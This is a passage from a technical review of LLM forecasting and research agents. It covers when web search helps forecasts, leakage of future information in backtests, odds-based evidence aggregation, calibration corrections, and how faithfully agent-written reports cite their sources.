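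Half of these six cases came just after the market opened, and none came just before it closed. This makes sense because there may be little relevant news to find at the opening, while a search near the close can turn up almost decisive evidence. The score also magnifies late gains. If the market's Brier score is 0.02, a model that improves from 0.04 to 0.02 gains a whole point of skill.

The type of question seems to matter more than the timing. Search helped all ten models on economic and sports questions, but it hurt seven of them on politics and six on science and technology. The worst case was GPT-5.2 on politics. It almost matched the market without search (−0.005) but scored −0.484 with search, meaning its Brier score was nearly one and a half times the market's.

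Lee and colleagues suggest two explanations. Useful information about politics may be harder to find through public web searches than economic figures or sports news. Searches can also return unreliable or contradictory material that makes a model's probabilities less accurate. For example, a model that reads ten articles speculating about a minister's resignation might raise its estimate even though none of them contains new information.

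FutureSim provides some support for the second explanation. When Goel and colleagues stopped agents from saving notes between days, all three models they tested did worse. If a search returned weak or outdated evidence, agents with notes often kept their earlier, reasonable estimate, while those without notes were more likely to start again from scratch and move too far towards a plausible but unsupported answer. However, some agents with notes treated their own earlier reasoning as established fact and became overconfident.

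Models may also search too much. In *TimeSeek*, Claude Opus 4.5 did best with four to seven searches (+0.109), worse with thirteen or more (−0.115), and worst with one to three (−0.811). It probably searched more on harder questions, so we can't tell from these figures how many searches it should have made.

Chance may also explain some of the six cases. Each category contains only 30 markets, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They compare adaptive search with no search, not with a single round of search, so their results don't establish whether the later searches caused the harm.

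### Training a model to search for forecasts

If search sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, a model might learn from experience when to use it. Search-R1 rewarded a model for correct answers to factual questions. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to forecasting, training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, on 2,113 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

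For each question, the model has up to ten turns to search, read pages and look up financial and economic data, with a limit of three web searches. It then submits a probability and receives a reward of 1 minus the squared error. A forecast of 0.5 always earns 0.75, and failing to submit one earns 0.55. The model attempts each question eight times, and training reinforces the attempts that earned more than the others. Good searching earns no separate reward, so a search raises the reward only if it leads to a better probability.

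Training reduced the average number of search attempts per question from 3.8 to 2.25. Since the limit was three, the untrained model must often have tried to search after reaching it. Afifi and colleagues report that the trained model sent fewer repeat queries after an empty result and relied more on the evidence it had. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. It also submitted a forecast almost every time, compared with 79% of the time before training.

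In one of the paper's example runs, a later search found relevant evidence that the first searches had missed. The model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026, using only information from before June 11. Its first searches returned old articles about Trump's hostility to the 2015 nuclear deal, and its estimated probability fell from 0.15 to 0.08. Its third search found an April article about current negotiations, and the estimate rose to 0.75. The question required Trump to attend in person, but when the model opened the article, it found that the talks were going through intermediaries, and it submitted a forecast of 0.20.

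No meeting took place, so the squared error was 0.04. If the model had stopped before the third search, its estimate of 0.08 would have scored better, even though it was based on the false belief that there were no negotiations. A single outcome can't show which process was better, so this kind of training needs thousands of questions.

On 265 test questions, the trained model had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 and at about 5% of the cost. But always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. The test was hard because the researchers chose questions on which the market was undecided and withheld the market price. Still, that price scored 0.189, so useful information existed that neither model found or used well.

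It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better searching. In a separate run with search turned off, training reduced the calibration error by a similar proportion, from 0.170 to 0.103. The model may have learned mainly to give less extreme probabilities. This simpler explanation fits Afifi and colleagues' results about as well as their own explanation, that the model learned to forecast by learning to search.

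### Leaked future information

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers in most of these studies ask models to forecast past events and try to hide the outcomes. If they don't hide an outcome completely, a system can appear to forecast well when it has looked up the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between leaks through training data, when a model has already learned the outcome, and leaks through the evidence available at the time of the forecast. Researchers can avoid training-data leaks by choosing events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Leaks through evidence are a particular problem when comparing one round of search with several, because a system that reads more results has more chances to find the answer.

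Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date. If these leaks were independent, the chance of retrieving at least one would be 5% for a system that read three results and 39% for one that read thirty.

Filtering by publication date is not enough to keep later information out of search results, because websites keep changing. When Alur and colleagues searched for news about the fashion company Tapestry with a cutoff of July 2024, the provider returned the July 2025 share price from a live display on an older page. Goel and colleagues had the same problem with the Brave search engine. On a simulated date of January 30, 2026, an agent asked about favourites for the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. Brave returned a page dated January 9 that named all three medallists, although the race took place in February.

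Such leaks can overturn a ranking. On a set of prediction-market questions, gpt-oss-120B appeared to be the best model Alur and colleagues tested, with a Brier score of 0.1076 against 0.1195 for Claude Sonnet 4. They then found that 17% of its news queries had returned future information, affecting 57% of the questions. The model's apparent skill came largely from finding and using this leaked information.

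The studies guard against this in different ways:

- Halawi and colleagues used questions that opened after their models' knowledge cutoffs and retrieved only articles from before each forecast date. They spaced these dates according to a question's official closing date, not the date it actually resolved. An early resolution usually means that the event happened, so the actual date would have given a clue.
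- Alur and colleagues had a language model check the search results for leaks. In a sample of 502, it caught 16 of 25 real leaks and wrongly flagged 65 clean results. Removing everything it flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 0.5 on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. Both changes are much smaller than the 0.0034 gain from adaptive search, although neither accounts for the leaks that the checker missed.
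- Goel and colleagues avoided live search altogether. Their agents could search only a stored collection of news articles, saved at the time of publication, and a program released each day's articles as the simulation reached that date. The agents had no other access to the web.
- Lee and colleagues used markets that resolved after the models' knowledge cutoffs, but for search results they describe only a date filter. Any leaks would make search look better than it is, so it may have done harm in more than six cases.
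- Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results and lines of text dated after the cutoff, and had Claude Haiku judge whether to keep what remained.

Strict filters can also remove legitimate evidence. When Claude Opus 4.5 forecast the question about Trump and Iran, two of its three searches returned nothing, and the filter rejected the only page the model tried to open because the page contained a later date. Its forecast of 0.35 therefore reflects the filter as well as the model's judgment. A test may underestimate what the same agent could do on the live web if the filter is strict, or overestimate it if the filter is loose. For this reason, Xu and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a system retrieves useful evidence and whether that evidence was available on the forecast date.

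The safest test is to forecast events that haven't happened yet. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their forecaster on open prediction markets, again without showing it the prices. By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed. The forecaster scored 0.1002 with search, compared with 0.1111 for the market price. Its score without search was 0.3609, much worse than if it had always answered 0.5. This is strong evidence that a forecaster needs current information, although recent news was probably unusually important because these markets closed within days of the forecasts. The test did not include a version with only one round of search, so the evidence that several rounds help still comes from the tests with past events.

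## How does an agent turn evidence into a probability?

Suppose an agent has found everything an analyst would want on the central bank's June decision: inflation, wages, speeches, minutes and market prices. It still has to choose a probability, and the evidence doesn't settle whether that should be 0.3 or 0.6. Most agents list points for and against in prose and then state a number. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) call this "narrative aggregation" in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. Every point may be accurate, but a reader can't work out the number from them.

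### Good evidence, poor predictions

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *RAP*, tested whether agents that can find evidence can also predict from it. They sorted 356,357 arXiv preprints into fields, such as speech recognition, and into research directions within each field. Agents could search only papers from before a given date. In one task, the agents judged whether a direction's share of its field's papers had risen or fallen between the last two half-years. In the other, they predicted those same changes a half-year ahead.

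Search raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on past changes from 52.3% to 72.6%. On future changes, its accuracy was 53.1% without search and 52.7% with it, hardly better than a coin toss. The four other models with the largest gains on past changes also predicted future changes less accurately with search.

Six-month changes in publication share may be close to unpredictable, in which case no use of the evidence would help much. But the agents also made poor use of evidence about the past. When Wu and colleagues counted the papers that GPT-6 Sol had retrieved in each direction, the count was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the model's own judgment. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 76.2% and 63.6%. The count had the advantage of using the researchers' assignment of papers to directions, which the agents couldn't see. The agents were also limited to a keyword search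 of one archive, so they might do better on the open web.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning in 150 agent runs on 30 live Polymarket questions for errors. In some runs, agents overstated evidence, treated the forecast as a fact to look up, or changed a probability without good reason. Runs with these errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without them, so checking outcomes alone would not have exposed the errors.

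An example from Cao and colleagues shows the gap between an agent's evidence and the probability it gives. Four systems forecast whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. OpenAI's o4-mini deep research ran 33 searches, cited strong earnings, a rising trend and analysts' price targets, and answered 0.75. OpenAI's o3 deep research came closer to calculating the probability. It noted that the shares had closed at $297.84 the day before and needed to gain 0.7%, and it assumed that daily moves have a standard deviation of about 1%. If daily moves are normally distributed, those figures imply a probability of about 24%. The system instead put the chance at 30% to 40%, then suggested a baseline near 50%, called the question a coin toss and answered 0.45.

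An open research agent called smolagents, running on GPT-5.4, gave a probability of 0.43. Cao and colleagues' own system, AuditForecast, used the same model and gave 0.19 after 12 searches. The shares did not close above $300, but one outcome can't establish which method is best.

### AuditForecast step by step

AuditForecast is a scaffold for yes-or-no questions. A prompt and a fixed output format make a single agent go through these steps:

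1. Choose a quantitative model. After a brief search on the current situation, the agent looks for a standard formula that suits the question. For Apple, it assumed that the price had no upward or downward trend and that its daily moves followed a lognormal distribution.
2. Fetch the inputs. The agent searches only for the numbers the formula needs. Here they were the overnight price, $296.71, and the typical size of a daily move, 1.53%.
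3. Compute a base probability. Reaching $300 would take a rise of 0.72 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.236.
4. Find factors that the formula leaves out, with evidence for each.
5. Check them for overlap. The agent drops any factor that the base already reflects and merges factors that have the same cause.
6. Give each remaining factor a multiplier and run code to combine them with the base.

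If no formula suits the question, the agent estimates the base from its own reading of the situation. The later steps are the same, but the starting point is then another unexplained judgment.

The last step uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the base probability is p₀, the calculation is

o₀ = p₀ / (1 − p₀)

o = o₀ × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

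p = o / (1 + o)

Each LR, or likelihood ratio, is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the event, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The formula is Bayes' rule in odds form. Multiplying the ratios together is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome.

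Suppose the central bank has cut its rate in 30% of comparable periods. The base odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429. An influential voting member gives a speech in favour of a cut, which the agent considers 1.5 times as likely if a cut is coming. Wages have risen faster than expected, and the agent gives this a factor of 0.8. The new odds are

0.429 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.514

and the probability is 0.514 / 1.514 = 0.34. The two factors largely cancel out, so the forecast rises by only four points.

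Suppose the agent also finds a newspaper article that predicts a cut. The article's only source is the speech, but the agent multiplies the odds by another 1.5, which raises them to 0.771 and the probability to 0.44. A second such article would raise the odds to 1.157 and the probability to 0.54. The agent would then consider a cut more likely than not because it had counted one speech three times. A similar error occurs if the base already reflects the evidence, for example if the "comparable periods" were chosen for their rising wages.

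### Checking two of its forecasts

In the Apple forecast, the agent applied three factors: 0.85 for an overnight fall in stock index futures, 0.78 for the shares' repeated failure to stay above $300, and 1.12 for strong earnings and a share buyback. Together they reduced the probability from 0.236 to 0.19. The first factor looks like double counting, because the starting probability of 0.236 probably already included the fall. The agent took Apple's overnight price about an hour after it read the futures, and by then the shares had slipped 0.4% from their close, much like the futures. Without this factor, the forecast would have been 0.21.

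A baseball forecast from the same appendix has a bigger problem, because its choice of favourite depended on an adjustment whose size the agent didn't record. The question was whether Seattle, with 11 wins in 26 games, would beat St. Louis, with 14 in 24. The agent used log5, a formula that turns two winning percentages into a probability, and adjusted the percentages towards 50% because it was early in the season, which gave Seattle a 0.47 chance. It then multiplied the odds by 0.90 for Seattle's poor away record and by 1.60 for its better starting pitcher, and forecast 0.56. Without the adjustment, log5 gives 0.34, and the same factors would raise that to only 0.43, making St. Louis the favourite.

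A reader can find both problems by redoing the arithmetic. With the 0.75 from o4-mini deep research, there is no arithmetic to redo.

### Does the structure improve accuracy?

Cao and colleagues ran AuditForecast on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, each within a week of the forecast. They compared it with an ordinary agent that alternates reasoning and search, and with the market price at the time of the forecast. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

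| Model | Questions from | Search and reason | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1494 | 0.1225 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.1060 | 0.0870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1494 | 0.1270 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1060 | 0.1074 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1617 | 0.1420 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1166 | 0.1284 |

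The AuditForecast scaffold outperformed the ordinary agent in every row, and on Polymarket, GPT-5.4-mini with the scaffold beat the full GPT-5.4 without it. GPT-5.4's Polymarket score improved most on cryptocurrency questions, from 0.1599 to 0.1257, and barely on sports, from 0.2538 to 0.2517. A formula is better suited to estimating whether a price will cross a threshold than to predicting a single match, which depends on many factors the formula leaves out.

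The base probability accounts for most of the forecast's accuracy. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base alone scored 0.0980, compared with 0.0938 for the full forecast. Two specialised time-series models, which received a year of past data for each question, scored about 0.124. For stock prices, the base alone also beat the market price, which suggests these markets were not very hard to beat. But on the 126 Polymarket questions that Chai and colleagues used, the market price scored 0.134 and beat every agent they tested.

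Cao and colleagues also compared AuditForecast with three research agents on 142 Polymarket questions. AuditForecast had the best Brier score, the fewest searches and the lowest cost per question. But two of the agents, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini deep research, run on older models. Only the comparison with smolagents, which also used GPT-5.4, tests the scaffold rather than the model. AuditForecast cost less than smolagents, so more computation can't explain its advantage.

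The ablations are weaker evidence because they use only 37 questions. The full system's average squared error was 0.0764. It rose to 0.0817 without the check against the base, 0.0824 without the check for shared causes, 0.0815 when the model combined the factors in prose instead of multiplying odds, and 0.0807 when the agent added and subtracted probabilities instead. The largest increase is 0.006. Moving a single forecast from 0.3 to 0.5 for an event that happened would reduce its squared error by 0.24, and the average over 37 questions by about 0.0065.

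The check for shared causes reduces double counting. On questions where it led the agent to merge factors, the agent kept an average of 1.1 factors with the check and 2.6 without it. For a base probability of 0.5, the average combined adjustment would be about four percentage points with the check and six without it.

A larger test of 149 questions compared AuditForecast with a looser format in which GPT-5.4 listed evidence, weighted each item and chose how to combine the weights. AuditForecast scored 0.1151 on Polymarket and 0.1462 on Kalshi, while the looser format scored 0.1241 and 0.1596. In the looser format, GPT-5.4 almost always started from 0.5 and added or subtracted the weights. The arithmetic was easy to follow, but nothing justified starting from 0.5.

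The right base also depends on the question. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Wang (2026) compared several simple forecasters on 16 sets of ForecastBench questions. One only counted how often a data series had risen over past periods of the same length. Its average score was 0.1841, almost the same as that of a system that chose among methods according to the evidence available (0.1839). Historical counts worked well for economic data and armed conflicts, but methods that used the market price did better on one later set of prediction-market questions. Wang's forecasters followed fixed rules and didn't search the live web, so the test compares sources of evidence and doesn't measure how well current models reason.

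### Were the factors right?

After the events resolved, Cao and colleagues used a language model to research what had happened to each stock and judge AuditForecast's factors. It judged that 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction and 66% were reasonable in size. When the size was wrong, the agent had usually overstated the factor.

Such ratings are hard to interpret because the judge knew what had happened. A good factor can still be followed by the less likely outcome. With a base of 0.5, a correct multiplier of 1.2 gives a probability of 0.545, so the event fails to happen 45% of the time. One outcome is also not enough to determine whether the multiplier should have been 1.2 or 1.4. The finding that the agent overstates factors is more useful if it holds across many questions, because moving every multiplier closer to 1 would then be a simple correction.

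The audit also found cases where the agent failed to use evidence that its searches had found. News of a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad rise in share prices on April 22. The agent's search summaries often mentioned the ceasefire, but only about half of the stock forecasts for that day included it as a factor.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a similar odds calculation, but it did worse than the model's own judgment. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and then how typical if it weren't. The ratio of the two ratings was the multiplier. On 80 questions, the best version of this calculation had a Brier score of about 0.117, while an agent that stated a new probability after each search scored about 0.088 on the same evidence. Keeping the starting probability unchanged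 scored about 0.136.

To account for overlapping evidence, Murphy's calculation raised every multiplier to a power α between 0 and 1, which moves the multiplier closer to 1. In the best version α was 0.35, so a factor of 1.5 became 1.15. When Gemini rated each full search result without considering earlier ones, the best α was 0.05, which leaves the evidence with almost no effect. Murphy chose α on the same 80 questions, so even these scores somewhat overstate performance.

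The two studies may disagree because they multiply different things. Murphy used every search result, while AuditForecast uses a few factors that passed two checks for overlap. Neither study tested both methods on the same questions. The formula is sound, but it needs good multipliers, and a language model's estimates of them are still judgments.

### Updating the probability after each search

The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the agent that did better in Murphy's test, writes down a probability at each step, along with its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. It then chooses its next action. This written belief state is meant to keep the agent from losing track of earlier findings as search results fill its context. Murphy calls the agent Bayesian only loosely, because the model writes each new probability without calculating it.

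In one run, an agent estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. It started at 0.50. It lowered its estimate to 0.05 after a first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail, then raised it to 0.65 when it learned of President Trump's executive order and Google's change to its maps. The estimate stayed at 0.65 through seven steps of inconclusive searching. On the last step, the agent took into account that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which take years to update, and it submitted 0.28 for the name, which did not appear by the deadline.

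The record shows at which step the forecast changed and why. But no rule connects the fixed images to a fall from 0.65 to 0.28, so the size of the change is as hard to check as it would be in ordinary prose.

Murphy tested the belief state on 400 questions and scored the forecasts with the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 50. Adding the belief state raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. The index fell by 0.4 points for GPT-5.4, which could be due to chance. Murphy doesn't know why GPT-5.4 didn't benefit, but one clue is that the belief state made repeated runs agree more closely on prediction-market questions for both Gemini models and not for GPT-5.4.

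Chai and colleagues deal with an overfull context more directly, by giving the agent a notebook. When the agent finishes a line of inquiry, it updates the notebook and the program deletes the raw search results. The agent then continues from the question and the notebook alone. Each update replaces the old probabilities, their rationale and the to-do list, but adds to the evidence and search history, so the agent can revise its forecast without losing the evidence behind it.

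Using the notebook without extra training improved the Brier score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 0.221 to 0.193 on the 126 Polymarket questions. Chai and colleagues then trained the model, using another language model to grade the searches, evidence and reasoning in each stretch of work between notebook updates, without access to the outcomes. The grader gave the lowest possible reward for fabricated facts and deducted marks for unsupported changes in probability. The trained model scored 0.147, better than GPT-5.5's 0.205 in an ordinary loop but behind the market's 0.134. The same grading and training algorithm did not help in an ordinary loop, where the model received one grade for the whole run.

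### Many runs and a supervisor

An agent that keeps careful records can still be unlucky in its searches. In Murphy's example, four other runs on the same question missed the significance of the fixed map images. The AIA Forecaster addresses this variation by having ten agents research each question independently. Alur and colleagues report a Brier score on ForecastBench of 0.1182 for a single forecast and 0.1140 for the mean of ten.

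Averaging helps because the Brier score penalises large errors disproportionately. If two runs give 0.2 and 0.8 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. The average forecast, 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25. The result is the same if the event doesn't happen. But averaging can't correct an error that most runs share. The mean of the five WorldAtlas forecasts was 0.57, much worse than the 0.28 from the one run that took the fixed images into account.

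The AIA Forecaster therefore adds a supervisor. It reads the agents' reasoning, identifies where they disagree and searches for facts that could resolve the disagreements. For WorldAtlas, it might check how the site makes its maps. The supervisor then proposes a new probability, which replaces the mean only if its confidence is high.

This supervisor scored 0.1125, slightly better than the mean. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts but couldn't search scored 0.1168, worse than the mean, because language models tend to give outlying opinions too much weight. One that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191. The searching supervisor's advantage therefore seems to come from finding new evidence rather than reinterpreting the existing evidence.

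Other researchers haven't reproduced the benefit. In preliminary tests, Murphy found that a similar supervisor did worse than a simple mean. A simplified version of the AIA design had the worst average score in Wang's comparison (0.2054), but it used fixed rules and its supervisor only took a median, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

### Correcting for hedging

Alur and colleagues also found that language models hedge, giving probabilities too close to 0.5. A model might forecast 0.6 for an event whose true probability is 0.85. Changing the prompt did little to prevent this, so the AIA Forecaster corrects the final number with Platt scaling, a standard statistical adjustment. In the version it uses, the odds are raised to a fixed power:

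p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)]^√3

The exponent is about 1.73. A forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.67, 0.8 becomes 0.92, and the central bank forecast of 0.34 becomes 0.24. A forecast of 0.5 doesn't change.

Scaling improved the score for the mean of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the supervisor's. The complete system, with both the supervisor and scaling, also scored 0.1076, so it is unclear whether the supervisor adds anything beyond scaling.

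The correction adds no information about the event. It makes a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 worse, so it helps only if the original forecasts are fairly good. Some of the hedging may come from combining forecasts rather than from the models. The median forecasts of human superforecasters improved most with an exponent of 1.72, almost the same as the one Alur and colleagues chose.

A correction that works on one set of questions may not work on another. Alur and colleagues' forecasts scored 0.1104 when the scaling was learned from an older dataset instead of set to √3. Wang's correction, fitted to questions from 2024, worsened the score of the 2025 forecasts from 0.1846 to 0.1882. Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

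Some models need the opposite correction. When GPT-5.5 gave one side a probability above 0.8 in Chai and colleagues' test, that side won only 79% of the time. Scaling would turn a forecast of 0.8 into 0.92 and make the overconfidence worse.

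## Why do reports written in one pass go wrong, and does revision help?

The request about the central bank was for a probability and two pages of justification, and a report can be bad even when its probability is good. Unlike a long answer, a report has to cover every point that matters to the reader's decision, order those points so they lead to the conclusion, stay consistent across sections, and cite sources that support its claims.

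A language model writes from beginning to end and can't change what it has already written. If it writes the two pages in one go, it may spend a page and a half on inflation, where it has plenty of material, and have one sentence left for the voting members. It may open with the newspaper's prediction of a cut because it found that first, and mention the minutes that cast doubt on it only at the end. It may call a cut "likely" in the opening summary and then put the chance at 0.34 in the last paragraph, because it wrote the summary before working out the number. A reasoning model can avoid some of these problems by drafting in its working text first.

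Citation errors are harder for a reader to notice. Suppose the report contains this invented paragraph:

> Pay pressure is fading. Wages rose 3.1% in the year to April, the slowest growth in three years (Statistics Office, 14 May). The bank's main objection to a June cut has therefore gone.

The Statistics Office did publish a release on 14 May, but its 3.1% figure is for the private sector. The figure for the whole economy is 4.0%, and the release makes no comparison with earlier years. The source therefore doesn't support the sentence that cites it. The next sentence has no citation and depends entirely on the mistake.

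A program that checks whether the link works, or whether "3.1%" appears on the page, would miss the error. So would WebGPT's rule that quotes must match the page word for word, because a model can write a false sentence around an accurate quote. Finding the error requires comparing the finished sentence with the source, and a single pass ends before that.

### A staged agent compared with models that only search

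*Mind2Report* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such reports leave out. Business experts wrote 200 research requests, such as one for an analysis of how price wars among language models affect the cloud computing market, and listed the key points a good report on each should contain.

The agent, also called Mind2Report, first asks the user to clarify the request. It runs a preliminary search, writes an outline and searches for each part of it, saving only evidence that passes checks for completeness, freshness and variety of sources. It then writes the report one segment at a time, without revising finished segments, and matches the statements to their references.

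Mind2Report runs mainly on DeepSeek-V3.1, so the fairest comparison is with the same model working without the stages.

| Measure | Reasoning only | Reasoning and search | Mind2Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key points covered | 13.9% | 31.2% | 75.4% |
| Structure, out of 100 | 37.3 | 48.0 | 85.2 |
| Sources from the right period | 9.7% | 54.4% | 90.5% |
| Consistency | 27.8% | 37.5% | 75.8% |
| Length, relative to reasoning only | 1 | 1.7 | 17 |
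| Time | 31 seconds | 56 seconds | 385 seconds |

Four other models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 26% to 33% of the key points when they could reason and search.

The consistency score is the share of pairs of similar statements in a report that don't contradict each other. Taken literally, DeepSeek's score means that most such pairs in its reports were contradictory, which is hard to believe. The language model that judged them may have counted figures for different dates or regions as contradictions. The score is more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how often reports contradict themselves.

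Search more than doubled the share of key points covered, and the staged agent more than doubled it again. But the agent's reports were ten times as long as those from reasoning and search, and the measure doesn't penalise length. In an ablation, Cheng and colleagues had the agent write the whole report at once instead of in segments. The report shrank to about a quarter of its length, but coverage fell only to 62.4%, which is twice the coverage of DeepSeek with search at less than three times the length. Most of the gain in coverage therefore seems to come from the work before the writing.

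Writing everything at once did more harm to reliability. The share of claims not supported by their sources rose from 6.1% to 19.8%, and consistency fell from 75.8% to 55.2%. But it was three times as fast, taking 125 seconds.

However, Cheng and colleagues report that writing in segments can weaken the transitions between sections. The agent's checks on evidence can also fail when several pages repeat the same error, just as an agent making a forecast can count one speech three times.

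### Do citations support their sentences?

Chen and colleagues, whose *Beyond Single-shot Writing* is mainly about revision, measure citation support in a typical way. A language model splits the report into individual claims and notes which web addresses each one cites. A program downloads those pages, and a model decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or don't settle it. This gives two ratios:

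citation faithfulness = supported claims / claims with a citation

claim groundedness = supported claims / all claims

If a report makes 100 claims, cites sources for 60 of them, and the sources support 45 of those 60, its faithfulness is 75% and its groundedness is 45%. An agent could raise faithfulness by citing sources only for its safest claims, but this wouldn't raise groundedness.

In a 2023 audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the answers of four generative search engines, including Bing Chat. They found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentences they were attached to, but only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations.

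Research agents haven't clearly done better. Chen and colleagues measured first drafts from four agents on three sets of questions and found faithfulness between 63% and 83% and groundedness between 29% and 65%. OpenAI's o4-mini deep research had the lowest groundedness, partly because it gave no citation for more than half of its claims on one set. Some of those claims may have been common knowledge or conclusions from earlier paragraphs, which don't need a citation. The figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2023, because the reports are much longer than a search engine's answer and a model did the checking.

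Cheng and colleagues report better results. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 10% for o3 deep research to 25% for an open-source agent called OWL, with Mind2Report at 6%. For o4-mini deep research, 83% of claims had support, compared with 64% to 80% in Chen and colleagues' tests. The same product's score can therefore differ by up to 20 points depending on the questions, the method of splitting up the report and the judge. A more lenient rule for dead links doesn't explain the better figures, because Cheng and colleagues count a citation as unsupported if its page is inaccessible.

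Some fields have hardly measured how often AI systems invent claims. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for investigations that use public information. More than twenty listed invented claims as a concern, but only one measured how often a system built for this work made them. That study found a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. Most of the research covered collecting and analysing information, and much less of it covered verifying or reporting that information.

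### Attaching confidence to each finding

A report could also state how sure the agent is of each finding, so that a reader knows which ones to check first. This is difficult for a whole report because there is usually no correct version to compare it with. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, address this by dividing the report into smaller questions. Their trained search model answers each question and gives a confidence score after every step. Researchers can then use questions with known answers to check whether the scores are reliable.

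On one such test, where a calibration error of 0 is perfect, the model's error was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. The method was slightly better than models without it, but its scores were still a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

One of the paper's examples shows a possible reason. The model was researching the investor Duan Yongping's principles, and its first search returned a headline with three of them: don't short, don't borrow money, and don't touch what you don't understand. Its confidence score was 3. When it opened the page, it found only the same headline, but the score rose to 8. Yuan and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how well the evidence supports the current conclusion, but here it seems to have risen because the model had opened a source.

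Scores for separate findings can also make a conclusion look more reliable than it is, because the chances multiply, as in the coverage calculation. If a conclusion needs five independent findings, each with a score of 90%, the chance that all five are right is only about 59%.

Yuan and colleagues' agent scored 34.1 for its reports on DeepResearch Bench, the test that WebWeaver used. The seven research agents it was compared with all scored higher, from 38.2 to 48.9, while GPT-4o with ordinary search scored 30.7. The agent also used GPT-4o for planning and writing, so an old model may explain much of its low score. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method significantly increases users' trust, but their experiments measure calibration and report quality, not how users respond.

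### Drafting early and revising during the research

Confidence scores can point to weak findings, but an agent still has to do something about them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, describe a Google system that starts to write before it has done any research and uses the draft to find out what is missing. It works like this:

1. Write a research plan from the user's question.
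2. Write a rough draft, mostly from what the model learned in training.
3. Read the draft, the plan and all earlier questions and answers, and write a question about something the draft lacks or gets wrong.
4. Search for the answer and summarise it.
5. Revise the draft with the new information.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 up to 20 times.
7. Write the final report from the plan and everything found along the way.

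The name comes from diffusion models, which start with noise and gradually remove it to produce an image. Here the noise is whatever is wrong or missing in the draft.

For the central bank request, the first draft might include the claim that wage growth is slowing, because it was slowing when the model's training data ended. In step 3 the model could generate a query for the latest wage figure, and in step 5 replace the old claim. This works only if the model flags the sentence for checking. A confidently worded but outdated sentence might remain after all 20 rounds because it doesn't look like a gap.

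The system's second mechanism is what Han and colleagues call self-evolution. At each stage, such as planning or answering a search question, it produces several versions, has a language model criticise them, revises each one and merges the results.

They compared the system's reports with those of OpenAI's deep research on 205 questions from various industries and on DeepConsult, a set of business and consulting requests. A language model chose the better report in each pair. The table shows the share of comparisons that each version won and its accuracy on two tests with known answers.

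| Version | Industry questions | DeepConsult | Humanity's Last Exam | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 35.0% | 19.6% | 21.6% | 61.8% |
| Plan, search in rounds, write once | 39.4% | 24.5% | 28.6% | 61.8% |
| With self-evolution | 60.9% | 59.8% | 29.4% | 63.0% |
| With self-evolution and a revised draft | 69.1% | 74.5% | 34.3% | 69.1% |

The complete system clearly beat OpenAI's product on reports, but most of the improvement came from self-evolution, not from revising the draft. That part of the gain warrants caution because the critics in self-evolution rate text for helpfulness and comprehensiveness, the same two qualities the final judge uses to compare reports. The system may have been optimized for what such a judge scores highly. On the two tests with known answers, self-evolution added only about a point, while revising the draft added five or six.

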